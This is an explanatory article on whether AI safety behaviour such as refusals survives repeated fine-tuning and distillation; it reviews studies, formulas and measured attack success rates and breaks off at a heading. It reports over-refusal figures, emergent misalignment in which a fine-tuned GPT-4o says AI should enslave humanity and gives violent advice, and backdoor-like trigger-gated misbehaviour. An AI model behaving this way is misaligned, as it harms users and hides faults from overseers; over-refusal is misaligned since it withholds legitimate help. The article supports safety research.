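# Whether alignment survives repeated distillation and fine-tuning

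## What is passed on when one model is trained on another

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another. Its behavior comes from training, and developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, be honest, and act on a stated set of values. An *alignment property* is a disposition that developers try to give a model in this way. *Trait* is a broader term for any measurable tendency, good or bad, that an experimenter tracks from one model to the next.

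Many new models are made from older ones. A developer trains an existing model further, or trains a new model on text generated by an existing one, and another developer then does the same with the resulting model. A sequence of models linked in this way is called a *chain*. Safety tests on the first model in a chain do not establish how the fifth behaves.

Chains can get long. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family links among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and found lines of descent nearly 40 generations deep. (The links depend on what uploaders chose to record, and they include conversions such as quantization, which stores the same weights at lower precision. So a line of 40 generations need not contain 40 rounds of training.)

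### How a chat model is made

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data for every stage of training. The first stage is pretraining, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. An optimizer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the next token across almost six trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. The result is a base model, which can continue nearly any document but does not consistently answer questions or decline to answer them.

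*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to respond like the examples it is given. Developers collect prompts with example responses, and training raises the probability of each response token given everything before it. The smaller Olmo 3 "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on about 2.27 million such examples, of which roughly 90,000 start from safety prompts.

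Next comes preference training, here by *direct preference optimization* (DPO). Each example holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, and training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ a frozen copy from before the stage began, $\beta$ a constant that sets how closely $\pi$ stays to that copy, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning finishes the job: the model writes its own answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

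Each of these later stages used other models. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote the responses to Olmo 3's safety prompts. For DPO, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Qwen3 32B also scored open-ended chat answers during reinforcement learning. The Olmo team evidently expected this text to pass on more than skill, because it filtered out responses that mentioned other developers or showed too much of what it calls "Chinese political values".

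The same teacher's text can also have opposite effects depending on how it is used in training. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses made the Olmo model worse, but training on the contrast between those responses and the weaker model's made it better. Knowing which model was the teacher is therefore not enough to predict how the student will turn out.

### Three routes from parent to child

A model's traits pass to another model most directly through its weights. *Fine-tuning* trains an already trained model further on a smaller dataset, so the child begins as an exact copy of the parent. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a small addition, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and an addition of rank 16, this means training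 about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Although the original weights are unchanged, the model's behaviour depends on the sum and can be quite different from the parent's.

A fine-tuned model can inherit its parent's weaknesses as well as its strengths. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) cites earlier evidence that attack prompts tuned against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned against unrelated models. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) treats every fine-tuned model as keeping its parent's knowledge except what fine-tuning altered or erased.

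The remaining routes are forms of *distillation*, in which a student model is trained to reproduce a teacher's outputs or token probabilities. When the student learns from outputs, it goes through SFT on responses the teacher wrote, which requires no access to the teacher's weights. The training text is called the *carrier data*, whether or not it mentions the trait under study. Some traits pass through text unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning. When the student learns from probabilities, the developer needs the teacher's full distribution over next tokens, which contains far more information than the single token the teacher sampled. In *self-distillation*, the teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher sees extra context, such as an instruction or a worked solution.

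### The distillation loss

Matching probabilities requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the form that Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, use for language models, the quantity to minimize at one position in a text is, up to a constant,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)=\sum_{v\in V} p_T(v\mid c)\,\log\frac{p_T(v\mid c)}{p_S(v\mid c)}$$

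Here $c$ is the context (the prompt and the response so far), $V$ is the vocabulary, and $p_T(v\mid c)$ and $p_S(v\mid c)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a token $v$ in $V$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average divergence over many positions in many texts.

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with one of only two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37, and training to reduce it pushes the student towards refusal. But if the carrier data consists of algebra problems, it contains no harmful requests and the loss has no term for refusing, so any change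 in the student's refusals is a side effect.

Swapping the two distributions gives the *reverse* KL, which weights each token by the student's probability and so penalizes the student for assigning high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The forward KL penalizes it for assigning low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. A student too small to match the teacher exactly therefore learns a different distribution depending on which KL it is trained to minimize.

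There remains the choice of whose text supplies the contexts. In *off-policy* training they come from another source, typically the teacher or a fixed dataset. In *on-policy* training the current student writes the response and the teacher supplies probabilities along it. Song and Zheng give the example of a student that makes a wrong step halfway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's own solution never visits that point and offers no guidance on how to go on from it; on-policy training does. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, covered both cases with one loss,

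$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fixed data}}[D]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{student's text}}[D]$$

where $D$ is the chosen divergence, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the texts named, and $\lambda$ the share of training on the student's own writing. With small students, fully on-policy training ($\lambda=1$) improved on the starting model by about twice as much as the standard off-policy methods did.

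Developers now build major models this way. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report describes training separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then merging them into a single student by on-policy distillation with a reverse KL loss. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the merger used more than ten teachers. Each expert is itself a fine-tuned descendant of the base model, so the released model is at least two steps removed from the base model before any outside developer modifies it.

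### Restarted and continued chains

When the process repeats, a great deal depends on where each generation begins.

```
Restarted chain: only data passes on
original weights + first data  ->  model 1, which writes data 1
original weights + data 1      ->  model 2, which writes data 2
original weights + data 2      ->  model 3, and so on

Continued chain: weights pass on
original weights   + data 1    ->  model 1
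weights of model 1 + data 2    ->  model 2
weights of model 2 + data 3    ->  model 3, and so on
```

If $\theta_n$ denotes the weights of generation $n$ and $D_n$ its training data, a continued chain follows $\theta_n=\mathrm{FT}(\theta_{n-1},D_n)$, which is how Ogawa and colleagues define parent and child. A restarted chain follows $\theta_n=\mathrm{FT}(\theta_0,D_n)$, where model $n-1$ generates $D_n$.

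Restarted and continued chains can fail in different ways. In a restarted chain, the data must transmit a trait again at every step, and any trait it doesn't transmit returns to its level in the original model. This can lose a desirable change or undo a harmful one. If the original model already refuses harmful requests, for example, each restart restores those refusals before training begins. A continued chain is never reset, so changes in the weights can accumulate even when every dataset looks harmless. Applying a result from one kind of chain to the other therefore requires an argument that it still holds.

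### Four outcomes and two rates

Along a chain of models, a trait can become weaker or rarer with each generation (*decay*), stay stable (*maintenance*), or grow (*amplification*). It can also disappear from the model's answers while something of it remains in the weights or internal activity (*persistence*), where a probe can detect it or a cue or a little further training can bring it back. Behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish persistence from complete loss.

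For refusals, the commonest measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the usual formula,

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(c_i,y_i)$$

where $M$ is the number of requests and $f$ equals 1 if a judge, normally another model, marks response $y_i$ to request $c_i$ as harmful, and 0 if not. Researchers use the name even when the requests are plain and involve no trick.

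A model that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so researchers also measure the *over-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. *XSTest* (2023), a standard test for over-refusal, consists largely of safe prompts that a model should answer.

One might guess that the two rates are opposite ends of a single dial, so that either would do. They aren't. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both in 21 open models and found a correlation of −0.032, which is to say none. Their measure of harmful compliance is close to ASR, and four of the models show how far the rates can come apart:

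| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

On the right-hand column alone, Qwen and Llama look interchangeable. Airavata manages to be both obstructive and unsafe.

Training can also change the rates by very different amounts. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a safety-training method and tests it on Llama-3.1-8B at increasing penalty strengths. As the penalty grew stronger, the average ASR over multi-turn attacks fell from 31.32% to 23.63%, while refusals of safe prompts rose from 12.15% to 47.52%. Likewise, when ASR falls along a chain, the models may have become better at recognizing harm, or just more likely to refuse. They may even have lost the ability to write coherent answers, since long chains can degrade the text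 itself (model collapse).

Differences between judges also make results hard to compare. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two models from different families grade the same responses, the models agreed closely on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. The gap between an ASR of 20% in one experiment and 30% in another may therefore be due to different judges, so comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than comparisons across experiments.

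### Small losses over many steps

The question of what survives repeated distillation goes back to a proposal for training AI on tasks too hard for people to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out this method, *iterated distillation and amplification*, under the name "iterated amplification". In the amplification step, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. Distillation then trains the model to produce the combined answer directly. The improved model helps the same person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

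The hope that the final model will be safe rests on an inductive argument. If the person's judgement is sound and each round preserves what matters about it, then the last model is sound as well. The argument depends on each round preserving what matters, which Christiano and colleagues did not test. Their experiments used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person, and they measured whether the answers were correct.

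A later research agenda, "supervising AIs improving AIs", which Quintin Pope wrote up from work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, moved the question from this designed procedure to ordinary practice, in which each model shapes the training data of the next. Pope gives the example of a model with a slight bias against some group that is used to remove "factually implausible" texts from a training set. It removes a few too many favourable texts about the group, and the next model trains on what is left, which amplifies the bias without anyone intending it. The agenda also lists value drift over repeated rounds of self-training among the problems to solve.

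The simplest expectation is that each round of distillation or fine-tuning keeps a fixed share $r$ of a property, so that $r^n$ of it remains after $n$ rounds. If each round keeps 95%, about 60% remains after ten rounds and 13% after 40, the depth of the longest model families on Hugging Face. If each round keeps 99%, about 90% remains after ten rounds and 67% after 40.

Losses of this size would be easy to miss one at a time. Suppose the first model in a chain refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, and each later model keeps 99% of the refusal rate of the one before it. The first step would lower the number of refusals by about one in 100, while the sampling error on a test of 100 prompts is nearly two. Every developer along the chain could compare a model with the one before it and find no clear change, but the fortieth model would refuse about 66 requests in 100.

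All of this assumes that each step removes the same share of the property, regardless of the data, the training method, or how much of the property is left. In a real chain, one step might remove most of the property and the next nine almost none, or a later step might restore what an earlier one removed.

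## One round of fine-tuning on harmless data

Whether a chain loses its refusals slowly or all at once depends first on what a single step does. In an early measurement, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with ordinary answers. Training lasted one *epoch*, a single pass through the data. Each model then received 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

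On that strict count, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama's rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca, and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Training on deliberately harmful data did far more damage than training on these two datasets, to which nobody had added anything harmful.

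Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Longer training didn't necessarily do so, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful questions. The models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more readily than other harmful requests. Mixing refusals into the Alpaca data, a form of replay, only partly helped. With 500 added examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time, and adding 1,000 didn't lower that rate.

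### How much of the change is noise

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked how far to trust a single measurement of this kind. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on Alpaca and Dolly, repeated every run with five random seeds (which set, among other things, the order of the training examples), and saved the model after each of five epochs. Extra Llama runs brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and both models fulfilled a larger share of them after fine-tuning on either dataset.

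How far compliance rose depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs of Dolly fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, also mattered for Llama: its average score was worse at 0.7 than at 0, although the ranges across seeds overlapped. Temperature made no visible difference for Mistral. One Llama model, given the same hateful request twice, scolded the user the first time and complied the second.

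A nine-point spread between runs of the same recipe would hide the previous section's hypothetical loss of one refusal in 100 per step. The choice of measure adds uncertainty. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored answers to harmful requests in two common ways, by searching for stock refusal phrases and by using a safety classifier. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In most of these disagreements, the answer contained no stock refusal phrase but the classifier rated it safe, as with a reply that told the user to be kind to people online.

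Fraser and colleagues describe both of their original models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the pretrained versions, which had no chat training. If they used those versions, the models rarely refused requests even before fine-tuning, and part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

As a control, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself and then trained it on its own answers. These models ended up much less harmful than the ones trained on the datasets' answers. With the Dolly questions, safety improved for one epoch before falling slightly below the starting level. So fine-tuning does little damage when the model has no new content or style to learn. Unlike Llama, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after training on the same datasets. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to its fine-tuning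 service.

### Model families and training methods

Not every later experiment found a loss. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations, using four methods that leave the original weights unchanged. LoRA and IA³ add small trained components inside the network, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning train artificial tokens that the model reads along with the user's prompt. They discarded 29 models that crashed or could no longer hold a conversation, then tested the remaining 235 on the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues had written.

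The share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA³ tended to preserve safety or raise it slightly, while the two prompt-based methods tended to lower it. Among the model families, only Gemma declined significantly on average. Llama was fairly stable, Qwen gained slightly, and Mistral's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 15 points. Mistral's developers had documented no safety training for it, and it started with 55% safe answers compared with Llama's 94%, so it had room to move in both directions. In a smaller extension, 96 models trained on programming exercises showed a significant drop in safety, but their results did not differ significantly from those of matched conversational runs.

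The training method accounts for some of the distance between this result and the one from 2023, in which all the weights could change. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared the two approaches on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same Alpaca data:

| Further training | Harmful requests answered | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
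| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Training on 100 harmless examples, in about 25 weight updates, was enough to undo most refusals. The model also lost a good deal of its knowledge, and after 5,000 examples it scored barely above chance on a test with four options per question. The LoRA model in the last row is better evidence that safety in particular is fragile, because it kept nearly all its knowledge and still answered 45% of the harmful requests.

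The model family mattered here too. Qwen2.5-7B went only from 7.3% to 9.1% after LoRA fine-tuning on the same 5,000 examples. More safety training beforehand gave limited protection. Guo and colleagues first trained Llama on about 10,000 refusals, until it answered none of the harmful test requests. After they fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless examples, it answered 59.6% of the harmful requests.

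LoRA therefore doesn't guarantee the mild results that Taraghi and colleagues saw. Their LoRA additions had an eighth of the rank that Guo and colleagues used, and most of their runs used a tenth of the learning rate. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that LoRA training on grade-school mathematics also weakened safety substantially in two models, though less than harmful data did.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety depends on the task, even when the amount of data is fixed. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on four ordinary language tasks with 9,000 examples each, and attack success rates rose by 7.7 points on average. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 38% to 56% after it was trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, while GLM-4-9B's fell from 21% to 19% after it was trained to sort news articles by topic. In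 a chain of such steps, the retention rate $r$ would vary, and some steps would improve safety.

### Fine-tuned models that people share

All these models came from controlled experiments. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face. They started from about 2,700 descendants of four small models, filtered them by keyword, had a language model grade the documentation, and made the final choice by hand. For variety, they included a few models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals or trained on harmful data. The sample therefore favours well-documented models, and not all of its training data were harmless.

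Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points less safe than that model. One of the eight is the pretrained model from which Meta made the chat version, so it had no chat training to lose. The other seven averaged 3.1 points less safe, ranging from 14.2 points less safe to 6.2 points safer.

Four models derived from Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety, but their over-refusal scores were 20.1 points worse. The contrast was greatest in a model tuned to call software functions, which became 18.5 points safer but refused harmless requests 29.7 points more often.

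### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Fine-tuning on everyday instructions can make a model answer harmful requests. To explain this, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

Chat models open their refusals in very few ways. On the 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the experimenters forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore succeed by making such openings likely, without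 changing how the model continues after them.

To see whether real chat models work this way, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and computed, at each token position $k$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. This is the divergence between the chat model's next-token probabilities and the pretrained model's. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer is under way, in other words, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

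Standard training does little to teach a model to refuse beyond the opening of its response. Human-written examples for SFT rarely start to help with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one.

Fine-tuning then affects those first tokens most. Qi and colleagues followed one run on harmful examples step by step and found that the losses, gradients and shifts in the model's probabilities were all largest at the start of the reply. Harmless data can also make the model more likely to answer than refuse, since ordinary replies nearly always begin by answering the request.

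A change in the first few words of a model's answers can make harmful answers much more common. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time after a refusing opening and 70% of the time after a compliant one. If it opens with a refusal in 99% of cases, about 3% of its answers are harmful. If fine-tuning lowers that 99% to 50%, the harmful share rises to 36%, even though the model continues each kind of opening just as it did before.

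If this account is right, a damaged model should be easy to repair, and Guo and colleagues found that it was. Ten refusal examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after a 100-example fine-tuning run. Knowledge scores mostly held during such repairs, but they don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests. Forcing replies to start with "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful answers, most of all in the Llama model previously trained on 10,000 refusals, where the rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%.

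Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harm internally and that fine-tuning only disconnects this recognition from the output. The forced opening is weak support for that, because the same method works on a pretrained model with no safety training. Their analysis of the network's intermediate layers provides more relevant evidence. They decoded each layer as if it were the last and found that, after fine-tuning, the words that begin a refusal still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but the words that begin a compliant answer gained more. In the previous section's terms, this is persistence rather than complete loss.

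*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that models' internal states separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. Training can also extend alignment beyond the opening of an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO did.

### Rebound and driving force

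Shallow alignment identifies the weak spot, but it does not say how fast a given dataset will wear it down. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula for the change in an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model's reply counts as aligned, after one small step of SFT. Simplified to a single position in the reply, it reads

$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,a(1-a)\Big[\underbrace{-a\sum_v q_+(v)^2+(1-a)\sum_v q_-(v)^2}_{\text{rebound force}}+\underbrace{\sum_v\big(q_+(v)-q_-(v)\big)\,p(v)}_{\text{driving force}}\Big]$$

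Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $a$ is the chance that the reply turns out aligned. $q_+$ and $q_-$ are the model's next-token probabilities among replies that turn out aligned and unaligned, respectively, and $p$ is the next-token frequencies in the training data. The simplification assumes that aligned and unaligned replies share no tokens at this position, and that training's effect on a word in a training example carries over in full to the same word in the test prompt. The complete formula sums over all positions and weights each pair of contexts by how strongly training on one affects the other.

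The driving force is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its unaligned ones. The rebound force comes from the model's current output probabilities. SFT raises the probability of the words in the data and lowers the probability of other words, especially those that were already most likely.

Take again a model that begins its reply to a harmful request with one refusing token 90% of the time and one compliant token 10% of the time. The rebound force is $-0.9+0.1=-0.8$. Training data that contain neither token exert no driving force, so the rebound force acts alone and refusals decline. Data that always use the compliant token add a driving force of $-1$. If the model refused only 10% of the time, the rebound force would be $+0.8$ and would push it back towards refusing.

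Now suppose the training data are the model's own replies. Then $p$ is 0.9 for the refusing token and 0.1 for the compliant one, the driving force is $+0.8$, and the two forces cancel. The model does not change on average, which is close to what Fraser and colleagues saw when they trained Llama on its own answers.

The sums of squares measure how little the model's openings vary. The sum $\sum_v q_+(v)^2$ is 1 if the model always opens a refusal the same way and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely openings. The formula therefore predicts that a model that always refuses in the same words will lose its refusals faster than one that varies them, which suggests that Llama-2's 96.1% is a weakness.

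Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They first taught the models to refuse, using four datasets that ranged from one fixed template to refusals in many styles, and then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. At equal levels of safety, models trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster. This supports the theory but doesn't confirm the two forces, which are too complex to measure in models of this size. The derivation covers only SFT on limited data and assumes that the influence of one context on another stays roughly stable during training. Earlier work had already reported a pull back towards pretrained behaviour, and the formula provides a possible explanation.

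### When narrow training changes more than refusals

A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful answers to people who ask for them. A change of values would also show up in conversations where nobody asks for anything harmful, which attack success rates don't measure.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found such a change after fine-tuning on insecure code. Unlike Alpaca or Dolly, the data were bad, but only in one narrow respect. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, its answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity, and it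 sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment* and also found it in other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Insecure code alone does not produce the effect. In a control described in *Emergent Misalignment*, the paper's first version, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The model may plausibly be learning what the answers imply about whoever gives them, since slipping flaws into a stranger's program suggests malice in a way that helping a student who asked for flawed code does not. According to Nature Asia, Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour, but how it spreads to other tasks remains unclear.

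The spread is uneven but partly predictable from the original model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning. They could predict from that activity how aligned its answers would be after the fine-tuning.

Emergent misalignment can also stay hidden. When the training data paired insecure code with a trigger, the models misbehaved only if the trigger was present, so a developer who inherited such a model and tested it without the trigger would find nothing wrong. Misbehaviour can also return after retraining on good data. Huang and colleagues removed most of it with only a few steps of retraining, but a few steps on bad data brought it back, and it returned faster when the first round of bad training had lasted longer.

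## Three tasks in a row, in six orders

Most of the experiments in the previous section stopped after one round of fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) ran three rounds in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks: writing Python code, summarizing German texts, and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, which they went through three times. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each task, merged it into the weights, and started the next task from the merged model. They repeated this for all six possible task orders with both models.

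After each task, the models received 240 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and a classifier judged the answers. Before any fine-tuning, the ASR was 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama. The table shows the ASR after each task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral ASR (%) | Llama ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| code, summaries, science | 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 | 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 |
| science, summaries, code | 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 |
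| summaries, code, science | 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 | 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 |
| code, science, summaries | 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 | 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 |
| summaries, science, code | 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 | 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 |
| science, code, summaries | 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 | 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 |

In every order, the attack success rate (ASR) ended higher than it started. The final ASR averaged 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama, which started with stronger alignment. ASR did not rise at every step, however. When Mistral was trained on code last, after science and summaries, its ASR fell from 72.9% to 57.9%, or 36 fewer harmful answers out of 240.

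The first task did most of the damage. Averaged over the six orders, Llama's ASR rose from 5.8% to 23.2% after one task, 29.7% after two and 33.5% after three. The share of requests that Llama did not answer harmfully therefore shrank by 18%, then 9%, then 5%. A fixed retention rate $r$ estimated from the first task would have overstated the total loss after three.

### What the order changes

On Llama, the science task left ASR at 10.4% when it came first and at an average of 47.7% when it came last. Science was the only task that raised ASR in every position on both models. As Llama's first task, code raised ASR by almost 25 points, more than either of the others, but as the last task it lowered ASR in both orders, once from 38.8% to 24.6%. Code also lowered Mistral's ASR when it came last. On both models, the chains that ended with science were the least safe on average and those that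 ended with code were the safest. A repeat on Mistral with another random seed gave the same ranking.

A model's current ASR isn't enough to predict its ASR after the next task either. Llama's ASR was 30.4% after the code and summary tasks in either order, but after the science task it rose to 43.3% in one case and 52.1% in the other. The standard deviation across three seeds was 2.5 points for the order that ended at 43.3%, so the gap is probably not all chance.

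The rebound force from the previous section might explain why training on code sometimes lowered ASR. Once a model answers most harmful requests, training on unrelated data should push it back towards refusing, which fits Mistral. It doesn't fit Llama, which was giving harmful answers to only a minority of requests when code lowered its ASR. In that case the simplified formula predicts a further loss of alignment. Alternatively, a model just trained on code may give useless answers to harmful requests instead of refusing them, and ASR counts both as safe.

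Safety can also erode when every round trains on the same task. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them one after another. ASR rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. A single round on 5,000 code examples, with the same total number of weight updates, had raised it by 7.1 points on Mistral and 24.6 on Llama. Splitting the training therefore more than doubled the increase on Mistral and made little difference on Llama, though each figure comes from one run.

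Google's Gemma-2-9B lost much less. Its ASR rose from 2.1% to between 5.8% and 15.4%, with an average of 8.5% over the six orders.

A high learning rate probably added to these losses. Three models in *DataRx* (2026) lost much more safety on most tasks at $2\times10^{-4}$ than at $2\times10^{-5}$, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the higher rate. They also used only LoRA, at a single rank, on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024. Three tasks are too few to show whether the damage would have continued to level off.

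Other chains give mixed evidence on how much order matters. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) paired one safety task with one capability task. Models forgot more of the first task when it was the safety task. In some cases, later safety training improved performance on the capability task.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found in *SafeAnchor* that the order of tasks had almost no effect. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code, and its safety score fell from 91.4 to between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. In the order they followed most closely, the losses grew with each step (13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points), whereas Llama-3's had shrunk. The score fell to 24.9 after two more tasks, finance and science. It averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, so it isn't comparable with ASR. They also use 91.4 as the starting refusal rate when they set a threshold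 for repairs, which makes it hard to tell how much of the fall came from fewer refusals.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that task order greatly affected safety. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on everyday instructions from Dolly and then on mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. With randomly selected examples, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 31.9% over the stages of the chain. When they rearranged the three tasks after Dolly, the average was 7.8% in one order and 15.5% in another. A developer who tests only one order could badly misjudge how much a set of tasks will reduce safety.

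### Two kinds of replay

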